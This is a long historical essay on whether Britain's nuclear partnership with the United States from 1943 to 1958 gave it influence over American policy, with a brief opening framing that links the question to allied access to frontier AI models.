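# Did nuclear partnership give Britain influence in Washington, and what does it suggest for allies given access to frontier AI?

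## The question, and how to tell influence from coincidence

Since 1958 the United States has given Britain nuclear weapons technology on a scale it offers no other ally. The two countries exchange warhead designs and submarine reactor technology under the Mutual Defence Agreement, and Britain buys its long-range missiles from the United States. British ministers have often said or implied that the partnership also makes Washington more willing to listen to them on other matters, such as arms control and how to deal with Moscow. Critics think it instead gives Washington influence over Britain, because a country that needs American missiles will hesitate to refuse an American request. Historians have argued over this for decades, often using the same documents.

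The argument now also applies to AI. American companies build most of the leading frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models at the time), and Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests such models, often before release. If nuclear access gave Britain a say in American policy, that is some reason to expect access to AI to do the same. If British ministers mostly kept quiet to protect that access, other allies should know that before they agree to a similar arrangement.

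### What the United States supplies

The Mutual Defence Agreement of July 1958 lets the British and American governments share classified information on the design of nuclear weapons and submarine reactors. It ended twelve years in which American law had largely barred such exchanges. A 1959 amendment also let them transfer nuclear materials and the non-nuclear parts of weapons. Britain sent the United States plutonium from its own reactors and received materials it was short of.

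Britain acquired the missiles under separate agreements. In December 1962 President John F. Kennedy met Prime Minister Harold Macmillan at Nassau in the Bahamas and agreed to sell Britain Polaris, a submarine-launched missile. A formal sales agreement followed in 1963. Britain built the submarines and warheads, bought the missiles and much of the related equipment, and paid an extra 5 per cent towards American development costs. Agreements in 1980 and 1982 provided for Polaris's successor, Trident, which British submarines have carried since the 1990s. Britain draws its Trident missiles from a shared stock that the US Navy services in Georgia.

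British scientists and engineers at Aldermaston design and build the warheads, with some American components. Only the prime minister can authorise a British submarine to fire, and the crew needs no code from Washington. Macmillan committed the Polaris force to NATO at Nassau but kept the right to use it alone when supreme national interests were at stake. So a president could not stop a British launch by refusing permission. But if the United States refused to service missiles or sell parts, over a period of years Britain would have few working missiles for its submarines.

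### Seven terms and an invented case

This argument depends largely on four terms that people use loosely. An ally has *access* when another state lets it receive, use or test restricted technology or information. *Consultation* means that Washington asks for the ally's view before deciding, rather than just informing it afterwards. *Influence* is a change in American policy that would not have happened without the ally's effort. *Leverage* is something the ally can grant, withhold or threaten in order to obtain influence, such as the use of an airfield.

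The other three describe the ally's own freedom. *Autonomy* is the ability to choose and carry out a policy that Washington opposes. *Dependence* means needing continued American supply or permission to keep a capability working. *Subordination* is dependence that makes the ally follow American choices it would otherwise have rejected. A government can be dependent without being subordinate if its supplier never asks it to do anything it would otherwise reject.

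British and American leaders preferred a friendlier word, "interdependence". *Stalking Horses*, a study of American influence on Britain's early civil nuclear programme, helps define it. The study places nuclear partnerships on a scale from self-reliance to dependence. Between them is "sensitivity", which is how easily a state can meet its needs elsewhere when a partner withholds something. Interdependence concerns the state's ability to retaliate. By that definition, a historian who calls the Anglo-American relationship interdependent has to name what Britain could have cut off in return.

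An ally can be consulted often without having any real influence. Suppose a president plans to put missiles on a Pacific island, and the prime minister thinks the plan is reckless. The president calls her six times in a month. He asks good questions, sends her the draft announcement, and changes two adjectives at her request. But the missiles still arrive on the day the Pentagon had picked before the first call.

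Now suppose the president drops the plan, and the prime minister tells the Commons that her advice persuaded him. The Commons doesn't know that the Senate had removed the plan's funding a week before he first called her, and that he had already given up on the island by then. American policy moved in the direction she wanted, but she didn't cause the change.

Or suppose she warns him that if the missiles go in, American bombers will have to leave their base in Suffolk. His advisers write that the base is worth more than the island, and he gives way. This time she has influenced him, using the base as leverage. But any ally with a useful airfield could have done the same, with or without a nuclear treaty.

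### Four questions for every episode

The cases that follow, from the wartime agreement on using the bomb to the testing of AI models, all face the same test:

1. Did Britain want something that Washington did not already want?
2. Did American policy move?
3. Do the records tie the move to Britain?
4. Was the nuclear link the means, or would language, intelligence ties, bases or friendship explain it?

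All of these are harder to apply than they look. "Washington" means departments that quarrel with each other, and a British request often matched what one of them already wanted. Britain could still have had influence in such a case. If the State Department and the Pentagon were deadlocked and a British message led the president to side with one of them, the policy would not have changed without it. An ally that only gets a date moved has also had some influence, though far less than one that gets a treaty signed.

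The question about means is the hardest because the rival explanations are strong. *Public faces of the Anglo-American special relationship* lists a shared history, culture and language, similar political and legal systems, and an unusually high coincidence of strategic interests. The last is the most difficult to separate from influence, because two governments that want the same thing will often act alike, and an observer can easily mistake that for one persuading the other. Habit is another rival explanation, since the two governments were collaborating before any missile sale. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, observed in 1982 that the informal collaboration of the war years had become a permanent practice.

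Friendship deserves more weight than political scientists usually give it. Ashton (2022), in *John F. Kennedy and Harold Macmillan*, reports that Kennedy told a journalist he felt at home with Macmillan because he could share his loneliness with him. Kennedy's widow also thought it mattered that the president could talk to Macmillan almost as an equal. If their friendship did matter, some of Macmillan's influence may have owed little to the Mutual Defence Agreement and would have ended when he left office.

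Two checks help to separate these causes. The first is to see whether allies without the nuclear link did about as well. The second is to identify what British officials bargained with, whether a threat, a base, or technical knowledge that they had only because of the exchanges.

An American decision to supply Britain can also be mistaken for evidence that access brings influence. The American Interest's *The Special Relationship and Its Critics* (2015) points out that Kennedy's offer of Polaris ran counter to his own grand design for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons among European allies. American policy moved in the direction Britain wanted, but what Macmillan won was more access. Nassau alone can't show whether access then helped Britain change American policy on anything else.

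Claims of subordination need to meet the same standard. They require evidence that ministers would have opposed an American policy if Britain had not depended on American missiles. Showing that Britain depended on the missiles and also backed the policy is not enough.

### What memoirs and archives can prove

Macmillan's memoirs show how a participant's account can mislead. *At the end of the day* (Catterall, 2012) compares his published account of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 with what he did at the time. The account was distorted because Macmillan modelled it on Churchill's memoirs, the Cabinet Office required changes, and he wanted to rebuke opponents who said the crisis had exposed Britain's lack of influence. As a result, he wrote mainly about himself and Kennedy. He also included many extracts from his diary, and Catterall found that these skewed the account too.

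In one respect, Macmillan's memoir understated British influence. He played down British moves at the United Nations in New York to secure a credible inspection regime and an American guarantee that Cuba would not be attacked. In a later chapter, Catterall traced how Macmillan rewrote his experience of the crisis in successive versions. A memoir is decent evidence of what its author wanted readers to believe, and it can point a historian to files worth opening, but it can't establish that a president changed his mind, let alone why.

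Archives are better evidence of influence. Dated drafts can show that a president changed his position between Monday and Thursday, and a log can show that a British objection reached him on Wednesday. If an adviser's memorandum also gives that objection as the reason for the change, the case for influence is about as strong as diplomatic history allows. American papers count for more than British ones, because a British ambassador has good reason to report home that the president listened closely.

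The archives are incomplete because both governments still withhold nuclear papers and much of their business was never written down. William Penney, who directed the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston in the 1950s, reportedly learned much about the American programme over dinner with old colleagues from the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the bomb. Subordination is harder to document than influence, because a minister who decides not to raise an objection for fear of losing the missile supply may leave no record of having had one.

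### How historians read the relationship

The nuclear argument is part of an older one about the whole relationship. *Anglo-American Relations* contrasts the historian Harry C. Allen, who saw the relationship as naturally special, with David Reynolds, who interprets it primarily as a diplomatic device that helped Britain manage its relative decline. On Allen's view, Washington might have listened to Britain about as much without Polaris. If Reynolds is right, British governments always had a reason to exaggerate their influence, so their own testimony deserves less weight.

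John Baylis has written the fullest case for nuclear interdependence. He calls the 1958 agreement one of the most remarkable that two sovereign states ever reached. He credits much of its success to President Dwight D. Eisenhower and Macmillan, but also to an "advocacy coalition" of British and American nuclear scientists, defence officials and intelligence officers, who then shaped what the two countries exchanged. Ian Clark, who worked through the declassified British files for 1957 to 1962, also describes a special partnership, though one with tension and rivalry. This is strong evidence that the cooperation was real and that British scientists had something to contribute. But it concerns cooperation on weapons, and does not show whether Britain had more say over American policy on other matters.

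Thomas Risse-Kappen makes the boldest claim for influence. In *Cooperation among Democracies* (1995), he argues that Europeans affected American decisions on vital interests during the Korean War, the Cuban missile crisis and the test-ban negotiations, when no ally could match American power. He sees NATO as a community of liberal democracies whose members expected to consult one another, and he describes three mechanisms of influence. Norms of timely consultation gave allies a chance to speak before a decision. Allied leaders used domestic pressures as leverage. Officials also formed coalitions across borders, so that a British diplomat and a sympathetic American one could work together against the American's own colleagues.

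This account makes it harder to credit the nuclear link with Britain's influence. Looking back in *Domestic Politics and Norm Diffusion in International Relations* (2017), Risse (who had shortened his surname) wrote that consultation norms explained the strong influence of the British and the Germans in particular. West Germany had no nuclear weapons and no agreement like Britain's. In *Cooperation within nato*, Bures (1997) tested a similar idea on Britain and France in three disputes (Korea, the Suez crisis and the test ban). He hypothesised that both allies gained influence through coalitions with American officials and through their own cohesion, and thought the coalitions mattered more. France also lacked anything like Britain's nuclear access. If those findings hold, the nuclear exchanges may have given British officials more American colleagues to work with, but an ally could be heard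 without them.

Andrew Priest (2005), in *In American Hands*, studied the Polaris project from Nassau to the first British launch in 1968, including the day-to-day work between the two navies. He accepts that Britain faced a "deterrent gap" in those years, but argues that the agreement was extremely beneficial in the medium to long term and gave Britain significant diplomatic weight in negotiations with the United States and other NATO allies. Writers sometimes place him on the side of dependence despite this argument, perhaps because of his title. That weight is still some way short of influence as defined here, which would require evidence that it changed the American position in a negotiation.

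Malcolm Chalmers is a better representative of the critics. In his doctoral thesis, *Nuclear Weapons and British Defence Policy* (1987), he called the British force "semi-dependent" and set it among five commitments that post-war governments tried to maintain together: the imperial role, the defence of Europe, the nuclear force, the special relationship and self-sufficiency in arms. Close cooperation with Washington let them keep commitments they could not otherwise have sustained, but it also put them under pressure to make a "special contribution" to Western security to keep the relationship special. This is a plausible account of how dependence could shape policy well outside the nuclear field. It doesn't quite establish subordination, because Chalmers also traces the spending to Britain's own desire for great-power status, and ministers who wanted that status did not need Washington to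 push them into paying for it.

Nigel Ashton argues in *Kennedy, Macmillan and the Cold War* that the two governments meant different things by "interdependence". Kennedy's administration wanted more centralised control of the Western alliance, while Macmillan's government imagined a partnership. According to Ruane's (2003) review of the book, when Macmillan brought the term home from Washington in October 1957, he wanted a true partnership in defence and nuclear weapons, and he hoped that close nuclear collaboration would help to cement a wider partnership across the world. This report examines the hope for a wider partnership, which Ashton thinks was largely disappointed. He compares the American idea of interdependence to a truck pulling a trailer. The American defence and research budget was ten times Britain's. On his reading, the Nassau agreement made Britain look independent while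 giving Kennedy actual control. Ashton does credit Macmillan with a limited success in the test-ban talks.

Ashton concludes that nothing Macmillan said or did changed how Kennedy handled the Cuban missile crisis, while Risse-Kappen counts the crisis among his cases of European influence. They can't both be right about the president's decisions, but they may disagree partly because they look at different evidence. A historian who studies the telephone calls between the two leaders may reach a different conclusion from one who studies officials and diplomats, as Catterall did at the United Nations.

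### Autonomy, abandonment and entrapment

Alliance theory helps explain why a British government might knowingly accept dependence. The political scientist James Morrow argued in *Alliances and Asymmetry* (1991) that unequal allies usually trade different goods. The stronger state provides security in return for some of the weaker state's autonomy, which the weaker state may give up by offering bases or bringing its foreign policy into line. Morrow expected such bargains to be easier to strike than alliances between equals, and to last longer, because each side gives up what it can spare. On this view, some loss of autonomy is part of the bargain, and Chalmers's "special contribution" looks like part of what Britain gave in exchange for security. The model gives no reason to expect the junior ally to gain influence as well as security, so a British government that got both would have done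 unusually well.

Glenn Snyder, in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984), described two fears that allies have: *abandonment*, in which the partner leaves or fails to help when it matters, and *entrapment*, in which the partner drags them into a quarrel over interests they don't share. Easing one fear tends to worsen the other. A government that loudly supports its ally to keep it close will find it harder to stay out of that ally's next war. The more dependent partner usually has more to fear from abandonment, so Snyder's reasoning suggests that Britain would tend to err on the side of support.

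The Americans feared entrapment too, because a small nuclear force under another government's orders could start a war that the United States would have to finish. Kennedy did not want to share the decision to move from conventional to nuclear war with what he called "a whole lot of differently motivated and differently responsible people in Europe". This partly explains why his officials wanted control rather than the partnership Macmillan sought.

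An ally that fears abandonment can also look for a second patron. Ashton, in Ruane's summary, argues that Macmillan sought membership of the European Economic Community as a hedge against American unreliability, while keeping the American alliance. Macmillan did so after the Paris summit of May 1960 collapsed and he could not persuade Eisenhower to make the gesture that might have saved it.

He had reason to be cautious, because Washington had cut Britain off before. In 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which banned sharing restricted nuclear information with any foreign state, including Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb.

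## 1943–1958: how Britain lost its veto on the bomb and regained American secrets

The McMahon Act cut off a partnership that President Franklin Roosevelt had promised to continue after the war. When they voted, most members of Congress did not know about the promise, or that Roosevelt had given Britain a formal right to veto any American use of the bomb. No ally has held that right since. Britain gave it up in 1948 and spent the next ten years looking for a substitute. Over the same period, British governments were much more successful in their efforts to regain access to American nuclear secrets.

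### The veto of 1943

British scientists had worked out early in the war that a bomb was feasible, but Britain could not spare the money or the factories to build one. At Quebec, on 19 August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill merged the British project, code-named Tube Alloys, with the much larger American one. In the second article of their *Quebec Agreement* (1943), they agreed "that we will not use it against third parties without each other's consent". They also promised never to use the bomb against each other, and to tell nobody else about it except by mutual consent. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work from Washington.

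In return for a veto over American use of the bomb, Winston Churchill let the American president decide how far Britain could profit from atomic energy. In the fourth article of the Quebec Agreement, he disclaimed any interest in its industrial and commercial benefits beyond what the president considered fair, because the United States carried most of the cost.

The second article was about as strong an obligation as Britain could have asked for, because it covered any target and any base and required consent, not just consultation. On 30 April 1945 Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson, Britain's military representative on the Combined Policy Committee, warned London that the Americans would soon need to know British views on using the bomb. *Britain and Hiroshima* (Hymans, 2009) recounts that Churchill and Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, had a minor discussion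 about the proper form for giving consent. Churchill initialled the approval on 1 July, two weeks before the first test of a bomb. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945) record that Wilson told the committee on 4 July that his government concurred in using the weapon against Japan, and that the committee took note.

Washington therefore kept its word, but the veto cannot have changed American policy, because Churchill wanted only what the Americans already wanted. It is impossible to say whether a British refusal would have stopped the bombing, since nobody in London seriously considered one.

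### The McMahon Act and the bargain of 1948

Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, that "full collaboration" on atomic energy, military and commercial, would continue after Japan's defeat until both governments agreed to end it. In November 1945 President Harry Truman signed a memorandum with Clement Attlee, the new British prime minister, and Mackenzie King of Canada. It called for "full and effective cooperation".

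Attlee and Truman disagreed about what "full and effective cooperation" meant. Arneson describes their quarrel in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department paper written around 1953. Attlee argued that Britain had given up its own atomic work during the war for the sake of the joint project, and that the Americans now owed it the information to build its own plants. Truman replied that he had understood the phrase to cover only basic science, and had signed without being told that it included designs for a plutonium reactor. His officials also objected to putting plutonium plants in a country as exposed to attack as Britain. They thought the United Nations Charter would oblige them to register any new agreement, and that the publicity would damage the talks then under way on international control of atomic energy.

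The McMahon Act, which Truman signed in August 1946, settled the argument against Attlee by making it illegal for American officials to hand over restricted data, whatever the president had promised. Attlee's ministers still hoped for special treatment. According to Holmes (2016), in *The collapse and resurrection of the Anglo-American nuclear relationship, 1945-1958*, they worried in December 1946 that British support for international control might spoil their chances of "special privileges" from the Americans. They also agreed that if the control scheme failed, Britain should not accept an American monopoly. A month later Attlee and a few senior ministers secretly decided to build a British bomb. Brown, in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, gives distrust of the United States as one of their motives, along with fear of the Soviet Union and a wish to remain a great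 power.

Britain still had uranium ore that the Americans needed. In July 1946 the two governments had agreed to split new supplies equally, much of them from the Belgian Congo. Britain had no large plants to use its half, so ore piled up in Britain while the American programme ran short. According to Arneson, the Americans reopened negotiations in November 1947 with five aims, four of which concerned uranium. The fifth was to tidy up the wartime agreements. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the American Members* (1947) likewise give the purpose as removing misunderstandings and increasing the ore available to the United States.

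Tidying up the wartime agreements mostly meant ending the British veto. Senators Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper had learned of the consent clause that gave Britain this veto and were very disturbed by it. Robert Lovett, then under secretary of state, later recalled that ending the veto had been a main object of the talks. *Great Britain, the United States, and Consultation* (Jones 2011) quotes him as saying that officials got the new arrangement through partly "to kill the Quebec agreement".

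They succeeded on 7 January 1948 with a *modus vivendi*, an interim working arrangement. It ended the consent clause and gave the United States all the Congo's ore for two years, plus up to 2,547 tons from the British stockpile if needed. In return, the Americans agreed to exchange information in nine areas, including health and safety, radioisotopes, the design of natural-uranium reactors, and the detection of distant nuclear explosions. None covered weapons design. The arrangement also freed Britain from the fourth article of the Quebec Agreement, which had given the president power over its nuclear industry.

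The arrangement took the form of a committee minute. In a briefing text for members of Congress, the State Department explained that a *modus vivendi* was informal and had not been thought to need the Senate's approval. The House of Commons learned even less. Its members had never heard of the veto, so they could hardly protest its loss. When asked in October 1949 what agreements existed on the atomic bomb, a Foreign Office minister replied that cooperation was "not regulated by formal agreements" (Hansard, 1949).

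This was influence, though not much. American officials agreed to exchanges they had been refusing because Britain's uranium ore gave it leverage. The technology link cannot explain their agreement, since Congress had cut most of that link in 1946. Britain got rather little for its uranium, and Arneson conceded that in practice the United States was more restrictive than the British would have liked. The work on detecting explosions proved the most valuable part because it led to a lasting partnership in atomic intelligence.

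Giving up the veto was less clearly a mistake. British ministers could not enforce it, and American law left the decision to the president. But an acknowledged right would have helped Attlee two years later, when he had to ask for a promise with nothing in writing to support him.

### A promise that lasted a day

By then Britain had much more at stake. In the spring of 1948 British and American commanders had agreed that the US Air Force could launch nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union from Britain. That made British cities a likely target in any war, whoever started it. After fighting broke out in Korea in 1950, American bomb casings arrived at British airfields, though the nuclear cores stayed in the United States. The British chiefs of staff wanted a say in how the Americans would use the bombs.

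On 30 November 1950, with Chinese troops driving United Nations forces back through Korea, Truman told a press conference that there had "always been active consideration" of using the bomb. Attlee flew to Washington within days. The briefing papers don't support the story, sometimes told, that he talked Truman out of nuclear war. In its paper for the talks, the State Department noted that Truman had not authorised the bomb's use and that the press had given a false impression. It advised Truman to stress that he did not want to use the bomb, and to make no commitment restricting American action.

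Truman ignored the second piece of advice. *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)* (Jessup, 1950) records that on 7 December he told Attlee that the two governments had always been partners in the matter, and that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing. Truman said no, because if a man's word wasn't any good, writing it down wouldn't make it better, and Attlee thanked him.

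Truman's advisers undid the promise the next day. According to a memorandum that Arneson filed with Jessup's note, Truman left the meeting shortly after noon to go over the communiqué with them. Lovett reminded the group how much trouble Congress had made over the Quebec veto. Arneson then drafted new wording, the president approved it, and Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, obtained the British ambassador's agreement. In the published text, Truman no longer promised consultation. He said only that he hoped never to use the bomb and wished to keep the prime minister informed of developments that might change the situation.

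The two sides then argued over the minutes. American officials wanted the British to delete Truman's original statement, arguing that he had corrected it. The British left it out of the copy they exchanged with Washington but kept it in their own. According to the National Security Archive (2005), which publishes declassified documents, the British went home believing that Truman's personal word would hold as long as he was president. Arneson held that the United States had agreed only to the communiqué.

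That left Attlee with an assurance he could not quote and a public text that obliged Washington to keep him informed. The result was awkward to defend at home because Churchill, now leader of the opposition, knew he had once obtained far more. The two men exchanged letters about it in February 1951, and Churchill also wrote to Truman. Jones found that British and American officials worked closely together on how to answer Churchill. He thinks the affair probably explains why the fifth volume of Churchill's war memoirs never mentions the Quebec Agreement.

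### "Joint decision" and the airfields

Attlee's government had demanded a say over all American nuclear weapons and failed. It did better when it narrowed the request to American aircraft flying from Suffolk and Oxfordshire, over which it could reasonably claim a say. The Americans were still wary in talks during 1951. The air force chief, Hoyt Vandenberg, suspected the British of angling for an "implied commitment", and Paul Nitze, who headed the State Department's planning staff, resisted any commitment "limiting our sovereignty". Acheson was more sympathetic. He told colleagues that the question was one of life and death for the British, who wanted to know whether the Americans were "sober and responsible".

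These talks produced a formula, published in a communiqué when Churchill, prime minister again, visited Truman in January 1952. Use of the American bases in Britain in an emergency would be "a matter for joint decision", in the light of "the circumstances prevailing at the time". The formula did not cover bombers based elsewhere. British ministers could tell the Commons that no American bomber would go to war from Britain without their agreement, but American officials could cite the second phrase if there was no time to ask.

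American policy did change here, and the records link the change to British pressure, but Britain's leverage came from the bases. The Canadian case makes this fairly clear. Canada had no bomb and no prospect of one, but American bombers used its airfields, and the Truman administration gave it the same wording in 1952. Jones's account of the years from 1950 to 1954 is compatible with this. He argues that the Americans were impatient with British caution but knew they would need allied support in a general war, so British views could restrain them.

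The limits became obvious under the next president. In March 1953 Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, asked Dwight Eisenhower's administration to renew Truman's private promise to Attlee. Eisenhower and John Foster Dulles, his secretary of state, refused and would reaffirm only the formula on bases. They wanted freedom of action, and they thought there was "no point in whetting the appetite of other NATO countries". That December, at Bermuda, Eisenhower told Churchill that he expected to strike back at military targets with atomic weapons if the communists deliberately broke the Korean armistice. Churchill learned of American intentions in advance, as the 1950 communiqué had promised, but he had no right of consent.

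Harold Macmillan wanted more detailed arrangements, and in 1958 he got two. The first covered Thor, an American missile with a range of 1,500 miles. The United States stationed 60 of them in Britain, and the agreement of 22 February made launching them a joint decision. This time the hardware enforced the agreement. Twigge and Scott (2000) explain in *The Other Other Missiles of October* that a British officer's key started the launch sequence and an American officer's key armed the warhead. They think it virtually inconceivable that anyone could have overridden the British veto, because a launch crew included only one American. The American veto was less secure, at least at first. In 1960 a British launch officer accidentally armed a missile by leaning on the American keyway, and engineers had to modify the whole force.

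The second arrangement concerned the decision to launch. On 24 April 1958 Macmillan wrote to Eisenhower proposing that the two governments agree procedures for launching nuclear retaliation from Britain. Eisenhower accepted within a week and named the diplomat Robert Murphy to negotiate with Sir Patrick Dean, the chairman of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee. The British Embassy in Washington's *Aide Memoire* (1958), dated 14 May, set out the British side of the procedure. The chief of the air staff would tell the prime minister when aircraft already in flight would reach their stop line, and the prime minister would then speak to the president.

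The final text, *Report to the President and the Prime Minister* (Murphy and Dean, 1958), kept the provision that the two leaders "would speak personally with each other" before committing forces based in Britain. This applied to the Thor missiles, American strategic bombers on British airfields, and British bombers carrying nuclear weapons, though censors have removed part of the last clause. It did not apply to American forces elsewhere, and the United States kept the right to move its aircraft out of Britain to other bases. If radar showed an incoming attack, the American commander could send his alert bombers as far as a fixed line before anyone telephoned London.

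The agreement obliged the president to call the prime minister, if there was time, and to seek a joint decision about forces on British soil. The report restated the formula Attlee and Churchill had used, including its qualification about circumstances, and added a procedure for carrying it out, although Macmillan claimed in his memoirs that the agreement replaced their loose arrangement. An American official who briefed Murphy wrote that the United States could accept "no limitation" on its freedom of action, though he also wanted the two governments to act together as far as possible.

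Macmillan had his own reasons for wanting the procedures. According to Jones (2024), in *A matter of joint decision*, his government needed to work out how Britain would order retaliation at all, and Parliament was pressing for an agreement with the Americans. Jones also finds the agreement revealing about Britain's supposed nuclear independence, because some British bombers carried American weapons, and using those required a decision from both leaders.

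Later presidents renewed the understanding almost routinely. As far as the National Security Archive could establish, they also accepted every revision that prime ministers proposed, including one in 1965 to cover American nuclear depth charges stored in Britain for the Dutch navy. In 1960, however, when Macmillan agreed to let American Polaris submarines use Holy Loch in Scotland, he had suggested a joint decision for any launch within 100 miles of Britain, and Eisenhower had promised this only for British territorial waters. Beyond them, Eisenhower would take "every possible step to consult with Britain and other allies", which left Washington to judge what was possible. British ministers found this in October 1962, when they learned of a decision that Kennedy had already taken.

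### Suez as a baseline

Britain and the United States had their worst quarrel of the period after Churchill's formula and before Macmillan's procedures. In July 1956 President Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal company. Britain and France secretly arranged for Israel to attack Egypt, to give themselves a pretext for seizing the canal. Eden, by now prime minister, did not tell Eisenhower. The fighting began on 29 October, British and French troops landed a week later, and Eden called a ceasefire on 6 November, when they held only part of the canal.

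Eden stopped mainly because of money. Holders of sterling were selling it, and the Bank of England was using up its dollar reserves to defend the exchange rate. Britain needed help from the International Monetary Fund, which Washington would not allow while the operation went on. Macmillan, then chancellor of the exchequer, had been among the keenest supporters of the attack, but he now told his colleagues that they could not continue. In December, once Britain had promised to withdraw its troops, the Americans backed an IMF package of about $1.3 billion. Opposition at the United Nations, Soviet threats and a divided public added to the pressure. France faced most of these too, but it had arranged IMF credit before the fighting started, and its government would have preferred to carry on.

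At Suez, Eden chose a policy that Washington opposed and found that he could not carry it out. This severe loss of autonomy came almost two years before the Mutual Defence Agreement, when Eisenhower was not supplying warhead designs or missiles that he could withhold. A weak currency, or simply the memory of 1956, might therefore have produced later British deference even without Polaris or Trident. Suez also suggests that a British government without close nuclear ties was no freer to defy Washington on a matter it cared about.

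The Suez crisis did surprisingly little harm to nuclear cooperation. American officials had first raised the idea of basing missiles in Britain in July 1956. Suez interrupted the talks, but Twigge and Scott found that the Thor missile afterwards became a useful way to repair the relationship. When Macmillan, who had replaced Eden in January, met Eisenhower at Bermuda in March 1957, the missiles were the centrepiece of the meeting. The Air Ministry was sceptical of Thor, and the chief of the air staff thought it highly vulnerable to attack, but ministers accepted it largely for its political value.

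### How Britain won the 1958 agreement

Congress loosened the McMahon Act in 1954 to let the administration share information such as the size and weight of weapons, but British scientists still could not see the design of an American warhead. In January 1956 the American attorney general ruled that the government could also lawfully give Britain information on submarine reactors, but the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy then delayed the exchange.

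Britain responded in part by building a hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy from nuclear fusion and can be far more powerful than the bombs of 1945. It tested its first designs in the Pacific in May and June 1957. Two of them yielded about 0.3 and 0.2 megatons, short of the megaton their designers wanted. Some historians have called Britain's claims that summer a bluff, while John Baylis counts both devices as genuine but disappointing hydrogen bombs. Britain did not exceed a megaton until November.

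In June Macmillan was alarmed to learn that Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's disarmament negotiator, had given the Soviet delegation a set of American proposals without telling the British, Dulles or the president. Macmillan feared that a disarmament deal would halt tests and the production of bomb material before Britain had finished its own weapons. Stassen's move also broke a secret agreement that he and Eisenhower had made at Bermuda three months earlier to consult each other on proposals about testing.

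On 4 October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a warhead to New York. Sir Harold Caccia, the British ambassador in Washington, thought that with luck Britain could "turn this in some way to our special advantage". Macmillan wrote to Eisenhower on 10 October to propose pooling their efforts. The same day, a reactor caught fire at Windscale in north-west England. Macmillan's diary shows that he played down the dangers because he feared that full disclosure would alarm Congress and keep him from getting the secrets he was about to ask for.

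Macmillan and Eisenhower met in Washington from 23 to 25 October. Their joint statement, the Declaration of Common Purpose, committed the president to ask Congress to change the law. Eisenhower told Macmillan that only about four applications of nuclear science were too secret to share unless the Soviets already had them, and that the Soviets probably had two. When Eisenhower's officials met on 25 October to work out what Britain would receive, some worried about the president's "overly liberal" attitude.

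After that the work passed to the officials and scientists whom Baylis calls an advocacy coalition. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, and Donald Quarles of the Pentagon met Sir Edwin Plowden, who ran Britain's Atomic Energy Authority, and Sir Richard Powell of the Ministry of Defence. By 19 December they had an interim report for both leaders. Some Americans wanted the deal to include British know-how on civil power reactors, the British wanted royalties for it, and the Pentagon objected to bringing commerce into a military agreement. Eisenhower himself won over Carl Durham, the chairman of the joint committee. Baylis describes Strauss as an Anglophobe, which makes him an odd member of a pro-British coalition and suggests that the president's clear wishes may have counted for more than a shared outlook.

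Macmillan's remaining leverage was his consent to a pause in testing. In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of tests, announced that it would stop. The Western powers faced worldwide public pressure to follow, and Eisenhower was increasingly willing to do so. Britain still had important tests planned for April, August and September. If it stopped testing without American designs, it would be left with weapons that it could neither complete nor improve, so Macmillan was reluctant to accept a suspension until Congress had changed the law. Eisenhower wanted Britain to join a suspension, which gave him a further reason to press Congress.

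The dates are consistent with a link between the new law and Britain's agreement to suspend testing. Eisenhower signed the amended law on 2 July 1958, and the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement the next day. It took effect early in August, and later that month both governments offered to suspend testing from the end of October, when talks with the Soviet Union would open in Geneva. Britain completed its remaining tests before then. But Eisenhower had promised in October 1957 to seek the new law, when a suspension was much less likely, so Macmillan's reluctance to suspend testing can at most have sped up the change.

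American law still forbade the transfer of complete weapons, as Macmillan explained to the Commons (Hansard, *United Kingdom and USA Atomic Energy*). A Labour member, George Chetwynd, asked whether Britain would now have to duplicate American production at its own expense, and to a large extent it would. The agreement did allow Britain to buy a complete American submarine reactor.

### British achievement or American need?

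The 1958 amendment is good evidence that Britain's own weapons work helped it regain American secrets. Under the amendment, an ally could receive the most sensitive design information only if it had already made substantial progress in developing atomic weapons, which in practice meant Britain. Eisenhower (1958), in *Memorandum Concerning Proposed Agreement With the United Kingdom*, noted another condition, that the recipient make "substantial and material contributions" to mutual defence. Britain's airfields and its army in Germany would easily have met that condition without a bomb programme, but Britain would still have received no warhead designs.

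Technical meetings after the signing support the same conclusion. In September 1958 British scientists described their latest devices to an American team, which apparently had not expected them to know so much about boosting, a way of using a little fusion fuel to strengthen a fission explosion. The Americans called a recess. They had already signed the agreement in July, so this episode can't be why they signed, although it is often cited as proof that Britain earned the agreement. It does help explain why the exchanges then went so well.

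American need explains the timing better. Britain tested its first atomic bomb in 1952, but the test brought only small concessions over the next five years. When Eisenhower made his promise in October 1957, the British had not yet managed a megaton explosion. Sputnik, launched that month, had made the United States feel vulnerable and made allies, scientific help and missile bases more valuable. In the negotiations, which Timothy Botti recounts in *The Long Wait*, British ministers asked for much the same thing for over a decade, and American circumstances did most to decide when they got it.

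Baylis is also right that individuals mattered. Eisenhower thought the McMahon Act had been a mistake, and another president might have responded to Sputnik by spending more at home and sharing nothing. Ian Clark's *Nuclear diplomacy and the special relationship* starts in 1957, so it deals mainly with the bargain's consequences. The tension he found in the partnership is what one would expect if each government had signed for its own reasons.

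On balance, American need made the United States willing to share nuclear secrets in 1957, and British achievement determined that Britain alone received them. The episode counts as influence, since a determined British effort helped to change an American law, and Macmillan used missile sites and his consent to a test suspension as leverage. But he used that influence to obtain access, before the close technology link existed.

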